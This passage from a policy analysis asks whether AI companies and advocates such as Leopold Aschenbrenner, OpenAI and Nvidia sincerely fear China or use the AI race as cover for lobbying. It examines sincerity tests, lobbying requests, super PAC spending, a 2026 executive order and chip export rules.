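| Counterfactual | Would the speaker want the same thing if the rival dropped out? | Accept a slower pace or a stricter rule | Ask for the same thing and give another reason |
| Consistency across issues | Does the speaker support other measures against the rival? | Support them even when they hurt the speaker's business | Mention the rival only when it helps the speaker |
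| Timing | What happened just before the speaker raised the alarm? | React to news about the rival | React to a bill, a lawsuit or a contract |
| Consistency across audiences | Does the speaker say the same to officials, investors, colleagues and the rival? | Keep to one account of the danger | Drop the danger when it is bad for business |
| Response to evidence | Does the position change when the facts about the rival change? | Adjust the policy, or explain why not | Find support for the same policy in any news |
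| Cost | Has the speaker given up something for this position? | Sometimes accept a loss | Avoid any loss that brings no return |

The counterfactual test, whether someone would still want faster AI development without the rival, is closest to the definition of cover. The best substitute for running it is checking what they wanted before the rival came up. OpenAI's founders, for instance, were already racing Google. The test can mislead when a person has two good reasons for speed. Someone who fears China and also expects AI to cure diseases would want speed either way, but their fear is still sincere.

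Consistency across issues is easier to check, since bills and lobbying records are public. But a sincere speaker may seem inconsistent because they disagree with others about what works. Chip sellers say that export controls push China to build its own chips, and if they believe that, they can oppose the controls and still fear China.

Journalists most often judge motives by timing, which produces many false alarms. Zuckerberg's 2018 warning came when Facebook was in trouble, but also when senators were questioning him. China's national AI plan was less than a year old, so Facebook's new business need coincided with a real change in the world.

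Telling different audiences different things is weak evidence of insincerity if both statements can be true, as when Altman named Google as the rival to one audience and China to another. The evidence is stronger if a company tells US officials that Chinese AI is a mortal danger while offering to help China build it. Sarah Wynn-Williams's allegations against Facebook are close to this case, though the order of events differs.

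The reaction to R1, a strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows why it is hard to judge advocates' sincerity by how they respond to evidence. Transformer reports that David Sacks said R1 proved that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. That is a reasonable inference from a narrowing lead, but an advocate could also have cited a weak Chinese model as proof that light regulation was working. Someone who would argue for deregulation in either case is not basing the position on news about China, but they may be sincere and stubborn rather than strategic.

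Whether a speaker has made sacrifices for a belief is an unreliable test of sincerity. Some speakers who appear to make a sacrifice expect to recover what they gave up. And a speaker who has sacrificed nothing may never have had to choose between the belief and their own interests.

### How much should each piece of evidence count?

A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates two explanations. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

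Suppose, using invented numbers, that a speaker is equally likely to be strategic or sincere. A strategic speaker has a 95 per cent chance of profiting from the measure they want. A sincere speaker has an 80 per cent chance, because the people who know and care most about AI tend to work in it or invest in it. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19, so learning that the speaker profits raises the probability that they are strategic from 50 to about 54 per cent.

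Now suppose the speaker opposes a measure that would hinder the rival but cost the speaker money. If a strategic advocate has an 80 per cent chance of doing this and a sincere one has a 20 per cent chance, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the probability that the speaker is strategic rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

Profit alone is therefore weak evidence. Critics of the race argument often list who gains from it. Such a list can help readers decide where to look, but it barely distinguishes a sincere contractor from a cynical one. Listing a speaker's shares, salary and donors separately doesn't help much either, because a speaker who has one often has the others. The strength of the conclusion also depends on how common strategic advocates are. If only one advocate in five is strategic, opposition to the costly measure raises the probability that an advocate is strategic from 20 to only 50 per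 cent.

Political scientists use a similar idea in process tracing, a method for working out what caused an event from detailed evidence about it. They distinguish hoop tests, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, from smoking-gun tests, which confirm an explanation if it passes but weaken it only slightly if it fails. Most real evidence fits neither type exactly. The table adds an invented private confession to the two examples above and gives the probability that the speaker is strategic, starting from 50 per cent.

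| Invented evidence | Likely if strategic | Likely if sincere | Probability if found | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker profits from the measure | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Speaker opposes a costly measure against the rival | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Speaker privately admits that the rival is a pretext | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 49% |

Profit is roughly a hoop test for strategic motives. Evidence that a speaker would profit from a measure barely changes the likelihood that they are using China as cover, but evidence that they would gain nothing makes it much less likely. It remains possible because some strategic advocates want speed for ideological reasons. If the charge is specifically that the speaker wants acceleration for commercial reasons, showing that they expect no gain at all would rule it out.

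The private confession is a smoking gun. Few people write such things down, so its absence means almost nothing.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. On 4 June he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the race with China that predicted AGI by about 2027. According to Lawfare, he was already raising millions of dollars for a fund based on the same thesis.

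The $1.5 billion usually given as the fund's size dates from 2025. The fund peaked at about $45 billion in 2026, then nearly collapsed in July when AI shares fell and its borrowing multiplied the losses. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* reports assets of around $10 billion after a forced sale, mostly stakes in private companies. Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* reports that the fund was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September.

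About half of the remaining $10 billion is in Anthropic, according to *65 Prozent Verlust*, an article on the German site finanzen.net citing MarketWatch. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November. The fund's latest regulatory filing, which covers American-listed holdings on 30 September, shows nine other positions worth $1.58 billion. The largest is a $441 million stake in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. About two-thirds of the total is options to buy shares in companies such as Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells for data centres, and Sandisk, which makes memory chips. The filing lists these options at the value of the shares they cover, so the fund had less than $1.58 billion at stake. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* reports that all nine holdings fell after September. The fund may have sold some of them since then.

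Aschenbrenner plainly gains from heavy spending on AI, which is consistent with a strategic motive but doesn't establish one. On the counterfactual test, his essay suggests that he would accept a slower pace if China were further behind. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, he says that a tight race is the most dangerous situation and that the United States should "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make AI safe, perhaps by pausing for six months. Someone who wanted speed for its own sake would have little reason to write that. However, he also dismisses an international safety treaty as "fanciful", so he can promise restraint under conditions he doesn't expect an agreement to bring about.

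His fund also does not need the fastest possible progress to make money. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he wrote that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade", according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*. According to Freedom Bunker's hostile article *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), he expects three years' worth of AI progress in 2027 and says that share prices reflect less than one, so slowing to two years' worth would still beat the market's expectations. This weakens the suspicion that he must oppose any slowdown to protect his money. But investors had been worrying about a slowdown since September, which gave him a reason to tell clients that it would do no harm.

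His consistency across issues also counts somewhat in his favour. In the essay, he demands that AI companies "lock down the labs" against Chinese spies, which would require them to spend money and time. He also predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that "no startup can handle superintelligence". A government takeover could be bad for the owners of a company like Anthropic, but he wrote the essay before the fund bought its stake in early 2025, so he was not arguing against an investment he already had.

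Aschenbrenner announced the fund as the essay came out, two months after he lost his job at OpenAI, and some former colleagues told Fortune (2025) they suspected he had been preparing while still there. But his concern about foreign rivals predated the launch. While at OpenAI, he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models and research, and had given staff a talk that previewed the essay's themes. OpenAI confirms that he raised security concerns internally, including with the board.

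Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security is the best evidence of whether he was sincere, because he wrote it for colleagues and not for senators or investors. A strategic advocate would have had much less reason to send it, since complaining about an employer's security is a poor way to raise money. The memo may also have lost him his job. Aschenbrenner says it was the real reason he was dismissed, while OpenAI says he leaked internal information and that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". Even if OpenAI is right, a sincere advocate might be three times as likely as a strategic one to have written the memo. On that rough guess, a reader who began with even odds would now put the chance that he was sincere at 75 per cent.

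He has not clearly told different audiences different things. In a four-hour podcast interview in June 2024, he talked about Chinese espionage and his new investment firm, and said that if markets fully priced in AGI "you could maybe make 100x", so the same listeners heard both the warning and the sales pitch. The emphasis may have changed by the November 2026 letter, since Mint's long summary covers company revenues, robots, gold and the Mona Lisa but doesn't mention China. That is weak evidence, because investors mainly want to know about investments and Mint may have left China out.

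Evidence about China has so far been a poor test of Aschenbrenner's sincerity. When DeepSeek's R1 caused a fall in AI shares, he and his research director, Carl Shulman, bought because they thought investors had overreacted. He could have made that trade whether or not he worried about China. His essay contains a checkable prediction that the Chinese government would make an extraordinary effort once AI revenues soared and AGI looked close. Revenues have soared, but Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which a state drive for AGI would need. A sincere advocate should either lower his estimate of the threat or explain why Beijing has not acted.

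A spokesperson told Fortune that almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in the fund, and the July losses show that the risk was real. Sholto Douglas, his friend and former roommate, described his attitude as "literally putting my money where my mouth is". Douglas works at Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner's wife is chief of staff to its chief executive, so he is tied to the AI industry through friends and family as well as money. But his investment is evidence that he believes AI will grow very fast, not that he fears China, since the fund gains from that growth whether or not he does.

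The stake also gives him a reason to spread his forecast. If investors believe it, they may buy shares in the same companies, and if the government believes it, it may pay for the data centres and power plants that those companies supply. His views already seem to influence some investors. During the DeepSeek sell-off, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." He can believe the forecast sincerely and still have become less willing to notice if it is wrong. None of the six tests handles this kind of self-deception well.

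Some of his former colleagues doubt that he sincerely fears a different danger, that AI will cause a human catastrophe. One told Fortune that either he no longer worried much about it or he was "arguably being disingenuous". Raising money on AGI while fearing it looks odd, but the essay says that a lead over China is what would give the United States time to make AI safe. *ChanaMessinger's Shortform*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presumes that the fund is meant both to support that lead and to profit from it.

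Aschenbrenner seems to be a sincere advocate for protecting American laboratories from Chinese theft, since he raised the problem in private before he had a fund to promote. The evidence of his sincerity is much weaker on the trillion-dollar build-out, in which he has a financial interest.

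## What have AI companies asked for in the name of the race?

Aschenbrenner has only written about what he wants, but AI companies send governments detailed requests. Outsiders can check who would gain from each request and whether it would widen the American lead over China. For the counterfactual test, they can check whether the company made the same request in earlier years and gave a different reason.

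### OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March with a letter from Christopher Lehane, its head of global affairs. He asked for relief from state AI laws, free use of copyrighted works in training, help with data centres and electricity, and faster government purchasing of AI. He also proposed export rules that would keep advanced chips from China while helping American companies sell almost everywhere else.

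Transformer reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. The first claim is correct if the count includes "PRC" (People's Republic of China), which appears 19 times, and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party), which appears 12 times. Including them is fair, but "China" itself appears only three times and "Chinese" twice. The second claim is correct only for the five broad headings, which each bring up China somewhere. The two pages of detailed proposals on government purchasing never mention it.

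The count is weak evidence of motive, because Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance", a phrase that OpenAI quoted on its first page, and anyone who wanted something from the plan had a reason to mention the rival. The origin of the proposals is more informative. OpenAI wrote that they came from its Economic Blueprint, published in January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, and that only the copyright section was an update. R1 therefore did not prompt most of the requests, although OpenAI cited it as proof that America's lead was narrowing. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* describes technology companies in general as using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies.

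| Request | Who gains | Would it widen the lead? | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use of copyrighted works | Developers, several of which face lawsuits | It might prevent a handicap | OpenAI defended the practice in 2023 as necessary for useful models |
| Relief from state laws | Developers that sell nationwide | It depends on the law | OpenAI fought a California bill in 2024, partly as bad for the state's economy |
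| Support for data centres and power | Developers, builders and energy companies | Quite possibly | OpenAI's founders wanted more computing power in 2017 to match Google |
| Faster government purchasing | Companies that sell AI to agencies | It would spread AI more than improve it | Software companies had complained about slow approval for years |

OpenAI relied most heavily on China in its copyright request. It argued that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked. If American companies lost fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, it said "the race for AI is effectively over". The company had a lot of money at stake, because The New York Times was then suing it for training models on its articles. OpenAI had earlier defended the practice without relying on China. In December 2023 it told a House of Lords committee that nobody could train leading models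 without copyrighted works, and that models trained only on very old books would not meet people's needs. Google asked Washington for similar copyright rules in March 2025. In the passages quoted in Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan*, Google argued that AI systems need the data to learn.

OpenAI also did not show that the United States would lose its lead if courts rejected fair use. American companies could still buy the right to use copyrighted works, as OpenAI already does from several publishers. Buying licences for millions of obscure works might be impractical, and small companies might not be able to afford them, but OpenAI did not estimate the cost.

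The request for data centres and power is more closely tied to the lead, because more computing power allows larger training runs and more users. OpenAI asked for tax credits, loans and government guarantees. It also suggested exempting some projects from environmental review on national security grounds, and using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to move data centres ahead of other buyers of turbines and transformers. OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same office again in October, complained that the United States had added only 51 gigawatts of power capacity, and called electricity "a strategic asset". These measures could well help the country stay ahead. OpenAI would almost certainly have wanted them anyway, since Ilya Sutskever asked for far more computing power in a 2017 memo, before the founders mentioned China in their published emails.

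OpenAI complained that security approval for federal purchases takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. It proposed a faster route with several possible criteria, most of them about security. One was that the applicant's model rank in the top 20 on a recognised test. A model's test score is little evidence of whether its maker can protect government data, but this criterion would have favoured OpenAI over smaller sellers.

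### The campaign against state AI laws

In its request on state laws, OpenAI named one bill, California's SB 1047, which had already failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 to make developers test their most expensive models for catastrophic dangers before releasing them. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded the website stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

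The bill's opponents had other reasons to fight it. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, argued that the bill would hurt them. OpenAI told Wiener that engineers would leave California. But Anthropic, which had obtained changes to the bill, thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it even though it would have covered his own AI company.

The bill would probably have reduced the largest developers' lead over China only slightly, since most of them had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to do similar testing. The opponents had a better case on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot control what others do with such a model, so Meta might have stopped releasing them to avoid liability. Programmers around the world might then have built on Chinese models instead. That would have been a setback in the contest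 over whose technology other countries use, though not necessarily in a race to AGI.

After the veto, companies sought federal preemption, a rule that would override state laws. OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily share information about their models with the federal government in exchange for protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable ones. To show the need, OpenAI cited 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. However, most state bills never pass, and the number of bills is not an estimate of their cost.

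OpenAI also argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is true, but federal regulators would often have the same problem, so the argument counts against nearly any American rule, not just state laws.

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to senators that a federal agency license the most capable AI models. At another hearing two years later he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes, while Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked of winning against China. Chinese models had improved a great deal between the hearings, which could have changed a sincere advocate's mind. But a president hostile to regulation had also taken office, and OpenAI had a much larger business to protect.

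Congress did not give the companies what they wanted in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump tried to achieve part of the ban's aim by executive order, as Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* (2026) explains. By May 2026 OpenAI was pushing for state regulation, and Semafor reports that the White House had given it a "green light". China had not become a weaker rival in the preceding fourteen months. OpenAI may have decided that Congress would not act and that similar laws in several states were the next best thing. This suggests that it had wanted uniform rules more than it had wanted no state rules, and a company could want uniform rules even without competition from China.

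### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. Its network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which summarises election filings and press reports, the network claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, of which $50.3 million went directly to the main committee. Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million that year, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each.

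The group says it wants a single national framework for AI in place of differing state laws, but not all of its first advertisements, in December 2025, mentioned this. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that the one for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, never mentioned AI directly and instead referred to "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China. The article also cites a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep safety rules for AI even if development slowed. A group that opposes many such rules had an obvious reason to talk about China instead. But campaigns with sincere donors also choose the arguments that voters like best.

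Build American AI, a non-profit in the network, can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors. In 2026 it reportedly offered influencers $5,000 a video for messages about the threat from China. As with Meta's American Edge Project, paying for a message is evidence that the buyer expects it to persuade people, but does not show whether the buyer believes it. The larger problem is that viewers could not find out who all the donors were, so they could not fully weigh the donors' interests.

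The network spent more on one New York congressional race than on any other. Alex Bores, the legislator behind the state's AI safety law, was running for the seat. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Think Big spent over $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules and has received about half its money from Anthropic, spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June.

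NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won in November, with two races still uncalled. The network had spent at least $54 million. Public First spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The difference in success rates means little, because Leading the Future gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats. Most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarises a WIRED report. The losing candidates included Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, on whom the network and a closely linked group spent over $4 million.

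Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but supported state AI rules that the super PAC's funders opposed. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested about the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

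Some Republicans concluded that the race argument had failed with voters. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a lobbyist with technology clients, as saying that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where the party needed it. Advocates who used the argument only because they thought it would persuade people would now have reason to look for a more popular one. Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028, and if its advertisements then still warn about China, that would be modest evidence that its donors believe the warnings.

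The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the results by pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and telling supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. His reply did not rely on China. Because of the 60-vote requirement, opponents can still block a federal law, whatever voters think of the race.

### The executive order that Trump postponed

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way.

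The order placed few demands on the companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft under which developers could choose to give the government and "trusted partners" access to a new model before its release. The government would then have up to 90 days to find and fix security weaknesses that the model could exploit. The drafters wrote that nothing in that section of the order authorised mandatory licensing. Several leading developers already submitted models for voluntary testing by a federal centre.

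Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of the country's lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said. People familiar with the decision gave other reasons in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. One said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe. The same source called the order unnecessary, so the remarks probably didn't come from an opponent trying to embarrass the president. A technology industry source had more specific doubts about why the Treasury would lead the search for software weaknesses and whether companies could also share models with allied countries that wanted to test them.

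Axios reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to Semafor's sources, the three persuaded the White House to drop the order. Musk denied it. Sacks reportedly told Trump that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies and give China the lead. Officials did not publish a record of the calls, so outsiders can't tell what Musk and Zuckerberg said or whether they mentioned China.

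The two explanations for Trump's decision are compatible, since he could hate regulation partly because he thinks it would make the country lose its lead. But the order would probably have had little effect on that lead. Companies that feared the delay could have refused to take part, and those that took part could have kept improving their models while waiting to release them. A ninety-day delay therefore matters more for winning customers abroad than for reaching AGI first. Frazier and Rozenshtein support the order but grant that someone could sincerely think its security benefits too small to justify a delay. They also mention that companies released six models in one three-month period, a pace that might have overwhelmed the federal testers.

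Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. But *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, calls it scaled back and gives the review period as 30 days, a third of the longest period in the draft. The process remained voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with Trump attributing America's lead partly to his refusal to burden companies with regulation.

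This outcome slightly favours Trump's public explanation. A shorter review would address a worry about delay, but if he had simply hated all regulation, he would have had little reason to sign a similar order twelve days later. However, he was also under pressure to sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order, and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in the president's movement had asked for mandatory testing. Trump could have given in to them without changing his mind about the race.

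OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's source. This was consistent with its 2025 submission, which had proposed a similar voluntary arrangement. Supporting the order required little sacrifice, since it would have formalized an existing practice. Still, a company that opposed all oversight would more likely have joined the effort to stop it. OpenAI's submission used the fear of losing to China to justify federal review, and a year later the same fear was used to postpone it.

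### The pattern in *When the Chips are Down*

*When the Chips are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how technology companies have used the race argument to pursue policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It compares what industry figures said about China with the policies they wanted at the time. It finds that China remained the rival throughout, but the requests varied by company and administration. Transformer's article, which draws heavily on the paper, presents the evidence from advertisements, industry papers, hearings and government contracts.

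Defence contracts are among the clearest examples of what companies have sought in the name of the race. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, and Scale AI both pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. In January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the president that read "America Must Win the AI War". A company could want contracts like these without sincerely fearing China. But the Pentagon buys weapons because it has rivals, so a company that sells to it will naturally talk about them, whatever its motives.

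Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is reasonable, though the Air Force officers who overestimated Soviet missiles seem to have believed their own figures. A history of how companies used the race argument can show that it was convenient for them. To estimate how often it was a cover, researchers would also need to count the times companies asked for the same things without mentioning China, and the times they accepted a loss because of China.

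Two of the paper's four authors have ties to Transformer. Shakeel Hashim edits it, and Liu published the companion article there. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the journalism centre where Liu was working. Transformer discloses that the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, a competitor of several companies that the article criticises. The article also criticises Anthropic, describing its chief executive as a key promoter of the idea that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Like a company's interests, these ties are a reason to check the claims, but they don't refute them.

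### The companies' best reply

Companies can answer that their interests often coincide with the country's. A new power line helps OpenAI, but it could also help the United States train better models than China. Modern software may help government agencies work better, even though its sellers profit. If officials rejected every request that benefited the company that made it, they would reject nearly all of them, including good ones.

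Companies can also say that they know best how much a rule would burden them. Only the developer knows how many engineers a safety test would occupy or how long it would delay a release. This is a good reason for governments to consult companies, but it also lets companies exaggerate, because officials cannot easily check what they say. The biased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model has the same advantage over the decision-maker.

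Officials can partly solve this problem by asking for figures that outsiders can verify. OpenAI's 2025 submission included such figures for purchasing and power, saying that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months and that transmission lines can take ten years or more to complete. Anyone can check those claims against public records. For state laws, OpenAI gave only the number of bills, and for copyright it didn't estimate what licences would cost. Its claims about the lead are therefore hardest to check for these last two requests, which would free it from legal obligations.

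## Why does the same race lead companies to opposite chip policies?

In its 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the US government to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, has spent years asking to sell them there. Anthropic wants tighter limits on these exports. All three say the United States must stay ahead of China, so chip exports are a chance to test whether companies' positions follow from their beliefs about China or from how they make money.

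### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia from its founding in 1993 until November 2026, argued that China will have advanced AI whatever Washington does, because about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. In his view, the United States can only influence whose technology those researchers use. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA platform, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. While Chinese developers stay on CUDA, their work, including the models they give away to the rest of the world, runs best on American hardware.

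A ban ends that dependence. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei, which gets the customers and revenue it needs to improve its chips and eventually sell them abroad. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He also played down the military risk, saying China's army would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply.

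David Sacks, at the White House, argued similarly for withholding the best chips from China but letting Nvidia sell less capable ones there, so that Huawei would not have the market to itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. By December, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seemed to have concluded that selling an older chip could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead.

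### The case for refusing

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data but not enough computing power, a shortage their own executives name as a main constraint. Every advanced chip sold to them therefore helps with their biggest problem. Better algorithms can't make up for the shortage, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to them.

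Anthropic also disputes the claim that bans speed up Chinese chipmaking. Beijing launched its main semiconductor programmes years before the 2022 controls, so it was already seeking independence. China still cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, or make enough high-bandwidth memory. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The forecast is good evidence that Huawei is far behind but weaker evidence about the effect of bans, since Huawei's output could grow quickly and still shrink as a share of Nvidia's.

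The company wants the government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese access to data centres abroad and tighten controls on chip-making equipment. It also wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. It says these measures could help the United States secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also says a close race would pressure developers to skip safety work, a concern consistent with its chief executive's later call for a slower pace.

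Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) summarises an earlier submission that used DeepSeek as evidence that chip controls work. Anthropic said the Chinese company had trained on chips bought before the controls took effect and needed two to four times as much power to match American results. Sacks had cited DeepSeek's success as support for deregulation.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon transformative AI will arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling China a million chips in 2026 discourages its own chipmakers, who then produce 300,000 fewer chips of the same quality every year from 2028. By the end of 2030, China would have lost 900,000 domestic chips but would still have more chips overall than under a ban. By the end of 2031, it would have lost 1.2 million and would have fewer overall. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028, as Anthropic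 does, should therefore oppose the sale, while someone who considers imminent AGI a distraction, as Sriram Krishnan does, could reasonably support it.

### From the 2022 controls to the H20

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. A year later the administration changed the limits to cover both chips, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has much less processing power but a lot of fast memory. The memory makes it useful for running trained models.

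In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to close the H20 "loophole", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). In April the administration began requiring a licence for the chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. After Huang met Trump in July, the administration said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the licensed sales.

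Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) puts H20 sales in the third quarter at about $50 million. Nvidia (2025) reported total revenue of $57.0 billion for that quarter, so the chip the two governments had argued about brought in less than 0.1 per cent of the company's revenue.

### The H200 and the rule of November 2026

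On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) sets out the terms of the rule, which the Commerce Department published on 15 January 2026:

- Officials would consider each application separately instead of presuming refusal.
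- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the company sold to American customers for use at home.
- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chips passing through the United States on the way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

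Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing again held back. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, but it did not say how much of that came from the H200.

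On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason. Huang had resigned the week before. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* says he left after reports of affairs, including one with a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities have linked to Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Beijing denied trying to spy on him. The reports are a reason for investigators to re-examine his lobbying, but they are not evidence against the case for exports, which officials such as Sacks and Lutnick also made.

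The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department released a rule on chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than the computing power of roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for many American-owned buyers there. The rule took effect on 19 November.

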